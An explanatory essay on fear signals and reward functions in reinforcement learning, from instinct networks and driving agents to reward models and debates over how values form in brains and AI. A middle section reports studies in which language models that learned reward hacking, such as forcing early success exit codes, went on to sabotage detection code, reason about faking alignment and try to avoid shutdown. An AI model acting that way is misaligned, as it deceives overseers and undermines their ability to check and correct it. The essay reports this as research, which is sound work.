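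In a task where it had to find the right button among hazards, the agent with the instinct network had a median of 608 collisions across ten training runs of about 64,500 episodes each. Agents without the network had many more, including those that had practised on the earlier task. The agent with the network moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward, and it sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked the way to the button. The method depends on hazards looking the same in every task, just as an animal's inborn response to hawks depends on hawks continuing to look the same.

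The reward used to train the instinct network shows how easily a designer can write a formula with unintended effects. Grbic and Risi multiplied the reward for approaching the goal by m, so that needless interference would reduce the instinct network's reward. They also multiplied it by 1 − 100 = −99 whenever there was a collision. Progress towards the goal therefore becomes a large penalty if the agent hits a hazard. But if the agent hits a hazard while moving away from the goal, its negative progress is multiplied by −99, and the formula as printed gives a reward. This probably mattered little, because the main network usually headed for the goal in that stage of training.

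Grbic and Risi cite Hoehl's study of infants' pupils as a biological precedent, taking it as evidence that babies have an inborn fear of spiders and snakes. The study found signs of arousal, which is not the same as fear, but the engineering doesn't depend on the precedent.

### Learning a fear from examples

An agent that has to die to learn what is fatal is no use outside a simulator. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent fear through examples, much as a child might learn it from a parent's fright. The agent walked along a simulated pavement towards a goal, seeing only what was in front of it. If it stepped into the road, the episode ended with no penalty, so the reward gave it no incentive to stay off the road.

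The researchers made 38 three-step sequences of walking towards the road and 38 of walking elsewhere, and trained a network with a memory to tell them apart. While the agent was learning, this network compared the agent's last three views with the stored examples. If the network's confidence that the agent was heading for the road passed a threshold, which the researchers varied, the agent received a penalty.

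In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 26 examples of danger and extended it to a driving game. Each figure below is an average over five training runs.

| Fear | Steps survived, 2025 | Steps survived, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 117 |
| Penalty at every step | 61 | 44 |
| Penalty above 25% confidence | 129 | 126 |
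| Penalty above 60% confidence | 135 | 142 |
| Penalty above 95% confidence | 108 | 134 |

In both studies, the agent survived longest with a middling fear threshold, and in the second the advantage over no fear was clear despite the small number of runs (p < 0.001). But the task was to reach the goal, and the average reward for doing so was practically zero at every threshold in both studies, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy had scored 0.77. The 2025 abstract claims that the agent can solve such environments, but the study's results don't support this. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the agent does not solve this environment.

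The second row of the table shows an older version of the method, which penalised the agent a little at every step, however faint the resemblance to danger. In 2026 the agent lost about 22 points this way over 44 steps, or half a point a step. At that rate, it would have lost about 58 points by living as long as the agent without fear, but it lost none for stepping into the road, so it learned to die sooner. Sanchez and colleagues note that their penalty does not come from a potential, and a penalty that did would have removed this incentive.

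In the driving game, examples of good driving in the middle of the lane lengthened the agent's survival from 33 steps to 88, but its score fell from 4.7 to 1.4 because it covered less of the track. Examples of driving off the road made the agent perform worse. The best agent trained to fear the edge lasted 25 steps, because these agents had to drive close to the edge.

The memory network in the 2026 study stays frozen while the agent learns, so the agent's fears can't be extinguished. Sanchez and colleagues list this as a limitation. The ordinary reward can eventually outweigh the fear penalty, but the penalty continues even if the feared situation proves harmless.

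### A fear that prevents its own correction

Letting the agent update its fears would not be enough, because a fearful agent avoids the experience that would correct them. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 but carries a 1 per cent risk of a loss of 50. Its average value is 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the agent's danger model puts the risk at 10 per cent, the shortcut appears to be worth 1 − 0.10 × 50 = −4. The agent then avoids the shortcut and never experiences the large positive prediction error that most trips would produce, so its estimate stays at 10 per cent.

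Lipton's training procedure could produce this mistake. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, although danger is much rarer in practice. If one stored situation in twelve is dangerous, there are eleven safe ones for each dangerous one, and training on equal numbers multiplies the model's estimated odds of danger by eleven. True odds of 1 to 99, or 1 per cent, become 11 to 99, or 10 per cent. This does little harm if the best behaviour avoids such places anyway, as Lipton and colleagues assume, but here the best behaviour uses the shortcut every day.

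A starting value of −4 leads to the same trap. If something forced the agent to take the shortcut, five safe trips with α at 0.3 would raise the value from −4 to about 0.16, and the agent would then continue by choice. The chance of five safe trips in a row is 95 per cent. But sooner or later the accident happens. If the value is close to 1 by then, the outcome of −49 lowers it to about −14 and the agent never returns, so even an agent that starts without fear can become too fearful.

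A much smaller learning rate would keep the agent from overreacting. With α at 0.005, one accident lowers a value of 0.5 only to about 0.25. But the agent would need several hundred trips to overcome a starting value of −4. The usual remedy is to make the agent occasionally try actions at random, which lets it keep collecting data but causes some real accidents.

Animals can fall into a similar trap. Lenzi's mice learned to ignore the looming disc only when a barrier kept them from the shelter, and exposure therapy depends on someone persuading the patient to stay.

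### Handing over control

Hu, Huang and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (August 2026). Their driving agent hands control to an expert when its fear is high, then learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or a separately trained program. The agent still goes through the situation it fears and collects data about it.

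Fear in this system is a weighted average of the predicted chance of a safety violation and the uncertainty of that prediction. It acts in two of the three places where a designer can put a fear, as a penalty in learning and as an override. The penalty's weight rises when the agent's average fear exceeds a target and falls otherwise. The override triggers the handover whenever fear passes a threshold. That threshold depends on what the researchers call curiosity, an unsigned prediction error that measures the gap between what the agent expected to observe next and what it observed. This error makes the agent ask for help sooner, whereas in Pearce and Hall's theory such an error speeds up learning.

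Hu and colleagues trained the agent on 400 scenarios from recorded traffic and tested it on 100 others. They also made harder versions in which other vehicles behaved dangerously, for example by cutting in.

| Method | Collisions, normal test scenarios | Collisions, dangerous test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier fear-inspired method | 12.4% | 29.0% |
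| Fear with expert handover | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The new agent drove only slightly more slowly than the standard one, so lower speed alone doesn't explain why it was safer. But it also learned from an expert, which the standard agent did not, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the fear signal and how much from the expert.

Tests on a small wheeled robot included a better comparison, with a method that also learned from expert corrections but had no fear signal. The new method reached the goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses, while the other method reached it in 70. In one course, the expert stopped whenever another vehicle cut across. After several rounds of practice, the robot learned to steer behind the vehicle instead, so it hadn't simply copied the expert's caution.

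Handing control to the expert doesn't help if the expert avoids the shortcut too. Hu and colleagues also warn that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or in very unusual situations, which is when the agent most needs it.

### Reward models

Developers training a language model often can't write down a rule for what makes an answer good, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the prediction usually comes from the formula given earlier for monkeys' choices, with scores in place of values and β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores.

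A reward model is learned, but it serves as an inborn reward function for the language model. It is usually fixed while the language model trains, much like the scoring network that Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited. In one common method, a separate value network predicts the score an answer will receive. Prediction errors correct the value network but not the reward model, because the errors are measured against the reward model's scores.

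In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the effect of training a language model on slightly inaccurate scores. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising. Its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, because the language model had begun to exploit the small model's mistakes.

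These mistakes persist for a different reason from the exaggerated fear of the shortcut. That fear persists because an agent that overestimates a danger stays away from it and never has the experience that would correct the estimate. When a reward function overrates a bad answer, the agent keeps producing that answer, and the high score reinforces it each time.

### When learning to cheat spreads

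Developers also reward language models for passing automatic tests, especially in programming. A model can earn this reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can make the program exit early with a code that the test software treats as success. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied whether learning to cheat like this also changes a model in other ways.

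The researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. It cooperated with people who had stated harmful aims and reasoned about pretending to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

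Nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage. In a table of separate Q-values, rewarding one action doesn't change the values of unrelated actions, but a language model uses the same network for all its behaviours, so rewarding one can affect others. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks by itself. This resembles fear extinction that is limited to the place where an animal learned it, although the resemblance is only in the behaviour.

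MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating easy to learn by describing the tricks and choosing tasks where they worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But learning to cheat has also led to other misbehavior without reinforcement learning. Earlier in 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks. In tests afterward, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

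In the Anthropic study, the researchers prevented most of the spread from cheating to sabotage and deception by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, and the rewards were the same. Like the pups shocked either alone or beside their mother, the model learned different things from the same outcome depending on the circumstances.

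## The argument from the brain to the values of artificial agents

The language model that tried to sabotage code had never earned a reward for sabotage. People also come to care about things that no inborn reward could name, such as a football club or a good reputation. Several AI safety researchers have built an argument on this likeness, which runs from the anatomy of the brain to the values of artificial agents. "Values" here means whatever regularly influences decisions, from a liking for juice to a sense of justice, and not only the learned prediction V. The argument has five steps:

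1. Most of the forebrain, including the amygdala, learns its content during the animal's lifetime.
2. Genes can attach reward only to signals at predictable places in the nervous system, such as pain or a simple visual pattern, and not to learned concepts such as death.
3. Mature values are therefore learned from crude rewards.
4. Artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning resemble brains in the ways that matter here.
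5. Their values will therefore reflect what happened during training, and need not copy the reward function.

The argument combines Steven Byrnes's account of brain anatomy, Alex Turner's claim about genes, and Turner and Quintin Pope's theory of how values form. The three researchers disagree about some of its steps, and they disagree sharply about what it implies.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

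Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless to the animal until experience makes them useful. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains evolved reflexes and drives, and sends rewards and other teaching signals to the learning subsystem.

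On this view, an animal needs two systems for sight. The visual cortex learns patterns from whatever reaches the eyes, and these may include a dark shape growing overhead. But genes can't connect that pattern to an escape response, because they don't determine which cells will represent it. The superior colliculus, whose wiring is largely inborn, detects the shape without learning it, so genes can connect that detection to escape.

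In this model, the amygdala predicts what the steering subsystem is about to do. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that the brain has many parallel predictors in the striatum and part of the amygdala. Each sends its prediction to the hypothalamus or brainstem, and a dopamine neuron carries a correction back. One predictor might predict freezing and another salivation. Byrnes calls these circuits Thought Assessors, and according to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands.

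For example, suppose a predictor of pain in a child's brain receives input from three cortical neurons. One happens to be active when the child thinks of wasps, another when the child is outdoors and the third when the child thinks of bicycles. All three connections start at 0, pain counts as 1 and α is 0.3. A wasp stings the child in the garden. The predictor's output was 0, so the error is 1, and the connections from the two active neurons rise to 0.3. After ten harmless afternoons outdoors, the "outdoors" connection has fallen to about 0.01, while the "wasp" connection is still 0.3.

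This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with neurons in place of cues. The brainstem only has to register the pain when it occurs, which fixed wiring can do. In another child, the thought of a wasp might activate a different neuron, and the same rule would link that neuron to the pain. An inborn signal can thus become attached to a concept even though genes could not have specified where in the brain that concept would be represented.

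The recordings described earlier partly fit this model. Some dopamine neurons in the brainstem that project to the central amygdala signal an error for shocks, as a teaching signal for fear should. But their activity does not dip when an expected shock fails to come, so a different signal would have to lower a prediction that was too high. The tail of the striatum fits less well. Exciting its dopamine fibres after a tone, without a shock, produced no fear, although artificially raising the prediction should have produced some.

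### Whether the forebrain starts out blank

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026, preprint) offers evidence for the division from the kinds of cell in each region. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons into thousands of types by which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types. Different areas of cortex mostly share the same types.

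Chen and Macosko explain this by what each subsystem has to do. A general learning system can grow by adding copies of the same parts, whereas each inborn drive or reflex needs parts of its own. Swallowing alone requires dozens of head muscles to contract in sequence, with adjustments for breathing. In their account, the number of cell types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning subsystem, but faster than the number of neurons in the steering subsystem. For instance, if the number of types grew as the number of neurons to the power 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only 1.6 times as many types. With a power of 1.2, it would have 16 times as many.

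The pattern is what we would expect from Byrnes's division, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank. A memory chip has identical cells whether it is empty or holds a program. Chen and Macosko also use Byrnes's terms and his comparison between inborn drives and the special-purpose rules in tax software, so they interpret the atlases through his model rather than test it independently.

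A common argument from the size of the genome has a similar weakness. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each connection individually. But genes could still specify a great deal of orderly wiring with a few rules, just as a short computer program can print millions of digits of pi.

Neuroscientists and psychologists are divided over Byrnes's hypothesis. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would probably accept most of it. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, among its opponents. Other opponents think that evolution has "pretrained" the cortex, so it can do useful things before it has learned anything.

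The best evidence against the amygdala learning from scratch is that some neurons in the mouse basolateral amygdala respond to reward or punishment without training. Byrnes's model can explain these neurons if they receive inborn input from the steering subsystem and learn only their responses to predictive cues. Byrnes also accepts that genes determine the large-scale wiring of the learning subsystem, much as an engineer decides how the layers of a neural network connect before training it.

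These concessions make the hypothesis harder to refute. Even an amygdala neuron that responded to a looming shadow on first sight might be relaying a signal from the superior colliculus. A stricter test would be to silence the colliculus and see whether the neuron still responded. If it did, the amygdala or cortex would contain its own inborn detector.

Learning can also occur in circuits that serve an inborn response. Mice, for example, stop fleeing from a looming disc through changes in a small area that inhibits the superior colliculus. Byrnes allows that an inborn circuit may have a few settings that experience adjusts, much as a video game keeps track of a player's health and inventory without learning how to play.

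A reader of *The “short-term predictor”*, another post in Byrnes's series, suggested a compromise in which a few hardwired predictors work from birth while the main network is still learning. In the wasp example, some of the predictor's connections would be above zero before the child was first stung. The rest of the argument could still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that people learn complex concepts such as death, debt and friendship.

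### What genes can attach a reward to

In 2022, Turner argued that genes and engineers face a similar problem. Engineers who want an AI to value trees can't know before training which parts of the network will represent trees, so they can't write a reward rule that reads those parts. Similarly, each person learns the concept of death at some point in childhood, and it involves different neurons in different people. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.

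The same reasoning applies to thoughts of a partner's infidelity, of higher status or of money already wasted. But genes can attach reward to signals that always arrive in the same place, such as those from taste buds, pain fibres and the retina. An inborn detector of faces or of looming shapes is therefore consistent with Turner's argument.

Turner doubts that an inborn circuit could find the concept of a person by its location in the brain. This would require the concept to form in roughly the same place in everyone, but the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lack any concern for others that depended on it. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts at less than 4 per cent. He later raised his estimate to 8 per cent for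 several interesting mental events, then lowered it to 3 per cent. These figures are his subjective judgements.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the argument misunderstands natural selection. A gene variant that happens to produce a slightly better heart spreads, and over many generations hearts improve. Genes can build an organ this way without any access to the finished organ. If shaping an adaptation required genes to have access to its finished form, Miller argues, no spine, heart or retina could have evolved.

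Pope answers that the argument limits how genes can shape values but doesn't show that they can't. Chemistry likewise limits how a cell can work, yet cells work. The retina also differs from the concept of death. Nearly everyone's retina has the same kinds of cells in the same places, so genes can build nerves that connect to it, whereas young children have no concept of death and adults' concepts of it differ.

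The reply answers Miller's comparison with organs, but selection may still have shaped learned concepts indirectly. Some of Turner's other critics point to imprinting, in which a young bird starts with a crude inborn preference, learns what its mother looks like and then follows that learned image. Similarly, rat pups' genes don't specify their mother's smell, but newborn pups readily learn to approach whatever smell accompanies her handling. Turner's claim is therefore more defensible as the claim that genes influence learned concepts only through signals they can specify.

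### From sugar to altruism

Pope and Turner's shard theory, also from 2022, describes how values might develop from such signals. It assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, that the brain constantly learns to predict its next input, and that an inborn system reinforces the thoughts and actions that led to reward.

The argument's main example is a baby with an inborn reward for tasting sugar when hungry. The baby happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, and the reward makes it more likely to grab a pouch when it sees one. At this stage it has only a reflex. Later the baby learns that things still exist when out of sight. One day it turns round, sees the juice and drinks, and the reward makes it more likely to turn round when there is juice behind it. Over many such episodes, the baby's knowledge of the world becomes linked to its habits of getting juice,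 and eventually it can plan how to get some.

Pope and Turner call the resulting set of influences a shard. A shard is most active in situations like those where rewards formed it, and it pushes decisions towards what brought the reward then. An adult has many shards, which compete for control of behaviour. This would explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. They were rewarded mostly for helping children they could see, perhaps through an inborn response to smiles.

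The theory is less convincing about values that have no obvious inborn reward. When a reader asked how it explained romantic jealousy, the reply began with "I don't know", followed by some speculation about culture and the experience of being left alone. No inborn circuit can recognise a text message, and Pope and Turner also admit they don't understand what triggers the embarrassment that punishes a person for sending one while drunk.

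Miller objects that the theory leaves too little to genes. He cites a 2015 analysis that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. Growing up in the same family usually made almost no difference. Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable. The heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, but Miller argues that it should fall if genes supplied only a few simple rewards and experience shaped the rest.

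A trait's heritability isn't enough to determine how genes affect it. Mathematical ability is heritable, but Turner doubts that evolution built a circuit for algebra. Genes might instead alter how quickly some part of the cortex learns. They might also alter the rewards, and Byrnes points out that heritability could well rise with age in that case.

Suppose that one pair of identical twins gets an inborn reward of 0.8 from excitement, another pair gets 0.2, and all four children start with a value of 0 for it. With α at 0.3, one exciting day raises the value to 0.24 in the first pair and 0.06 in the second, a difference of 0.18. After ten such days the values are about 0.78 and 0.19, a difference of about 0.58, so learning has made the genetic difference more visible. If children also meet more varied situations as they grow up, luck in early experience should matter less.

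Rising heritability is compatible with learned values, but it doesn't show that shard theory has identified the right rewards. Byrnes describes a person whose inborn rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas once she hears them, but says he doesn't know what kind of reward could do this. Miller has a more fundamental objection, that shard theory doesn't address what problems human motives evolved to solve. He notes that regular features of the world, such as gravity or the behaviour of other people, can help genes build an adaptation. Calling the result "learned" may therefore hide how closely genes and environment fit together.

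### How far artificial agents resemble brains

Byrnes applies the comparison only to what he calls brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that would match the full range of human abilities by similar methods. It would learn a model of the world, plan with it and keep learning while it worked. Its code would contain a reward function, as the hypothalamus and brainstem do on his account. He expects such systems in 5 to 25 years, but adds that they could arrive earlier or later than that.

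Today's language models are an exception, because they are pretrained to predict enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins. By the time a model receives its first reward, it can already write a polite refusal or an insult, and it has absorbed many human ideas about which is better. A baby has no such store of examples to draw on. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) suggested that pretraining supplies the potential behaviours and reinforcement learning then selects among them.

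Byrnes largely accepts the exception. He thinks language models owe most of their abilities to imitation, which also makes them fairly good at following instructions as people intended. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026), he sets language models aside because they don't choose their actions mainly through reinforcement learning and planning. His conclusions about brain-like AGI therefore don't automatically apply to the systems people use now.

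How long the exception will last is uncertain. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that Byrnes published in February 2026, pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing share of language models' training. The commenter added that an optimist could expect such models to keep human-like goals even as they became much more capable, because they started by imitating humans. In training at Anthropic, a model's cheating spread to sabotage, which shows that rewards can change a pretrained model's behaviour well beyond the rewarded task. But the model could still behave well in conversation after that training, so the result doesn't settle how much of the original imitation would survive.

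Unlike genes, engineers can also stop training, search a network for its concept of a tree and write a new reward rule that uses it. They can also have one language model judge another's answers against written principles, which attaches reward to learned concepts such as honesty. Turner's limit on genes therefore applies to engineers mainly before training starts.

Neither option is complete. A judge that sees only the answers can reward the appearance of honesty. Byrnes accepts that inspecting a network may help, but doubts it would be enough for brain-like AGI. Such a system might have millions of concepts, some hard to put into words, and they would keep changing as it learned. A company that paused to examine them might lose out to a competitor that didn't.

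### How long learned values last

According to shard theory, the baby that learned to like juice comes to want juice, not the activity of its sugar-reward circuit. The baby has never thought about the circuit, so the rewards strengthened its thoughts of juice instead. Suppose someone later offers the grown child a wire that would stimulate the circuit directly. The adult can foresee that the wire would make them lose interest in drinking juice, so they refuse the wire. Pope and Turner think this is one reason people usually don't want to replace their lives with artificial pleasure.

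Under the learning rules, the wire has a value of 0 because the person has never tried it. A single trial might produce a prediction error of +10 and change the person's mind. The old values last because they keep the person away from the experience that would replace them, just as an exaggerated fear of a shortcut lasts because the agent never takes it.

This protection works only while the agent avoids the experience. If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of finding a loophole in its reward function by chance, its probability of missing the loophole is about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps. Training runs are often long, and a program that plans can also search for loopholes. Once it finds one, the reward reinforces whatever behaviour led to it.

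An agent that understands its own training might also avoid loopholes, as the adult avoids the wire, because it can foresee that they would change what it wants. To do this, the agent must have good values before it encounters the loopholes and understand itself well enough to protect those values. Pope and Turner's example makes this plausible for people but doesn't show how reliably it would happen in a program.

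Byrnes also distinguishes an agent's goals from its reward function, and considers it a common mistake to treat them as the same. He thinks training can go wrong even with a good reward function if the agent learns an unintended goal. Someone can therefore accept that values aren't copies of rewards without being an optimist. The difference between them might protect good values from a poor reward function, but it might also leave an agent with bad values despite a good one.

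### Where hope and alarm divide

Human values give Pope and Turner hope for artificial agents. Humans are the only known general intelligence, and many of them care about one another even though their genes could not encode the concepts of friendship or justice. If simple rewards for sugar, warmth and smiles are enough to produce such people, the rewards for an artificial agent may not have to be perfect. Engineers would need to reward roughly the right things at the right stages of training, and the agent would come to care about those things themselves. Engineers also have far more control over an agent's rewards than parents have over a child's.

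Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion about agents built with the reward functions now known. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he expects that, without techniques no one has yet invented, a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner about the word "crude" in the third step of the argument. They hold that crude reward circuits, together with learning, are enough to explain human values. Byrnes agrees that people learn their particular likes and dislikes, but he thinks the inborn reward function is intricate and would take perhaps thousands of lines to write as a program, even if an adult's learned desires would take millions or billions. On his view, compassion depends on specific social drives within the reward function. A program that lacked these drives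 would not become compassionate through experience, just as a game-playing program whose reward was always zero would not start to fight for justice.

The evidence on fear favours Byrnes on this point. Whether a rat pup learns to approach or avoid a smell paired with a mild shock depends on its age, its stress hormones and whether its mother is there. A simple rule that pain is bad would not explain most of this. Researchers have also found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that govern parenting, aggression and the urge to seek company after isolation, according to Byrnes and Asterisk. But an intricate system may still have a simple core that produces most of its effects, and no one has shown which parts of the system human kindness requires.

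The disagreement matters because most reward functions that engineers write are simple. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Simple repairs also tend to fail. A reward function can penalise only the misbehaviour it detects, so a capable agent could avoid the penalty by hiding what it does.

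He thinks a good reward function would have to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does. People seem to have one, because they can feel guilty about an act that no one saw. He explains this with the Thought Assessors, which let an inborn drive respond to a learned idea. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that human social instincts seem to prove that reward functions can produce agents that aren't ruthless.

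Byrnes also finds hope in the human example, but only if someone figures out how human social drives work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he treats those drives as a possible starting point for designing AGI, and says that finding code that would produce good motives is an unsolved problem. In his earlier post on reward design, he acknowledges that no suitable reward function may exist for AGI, and says that this would also be good to know.
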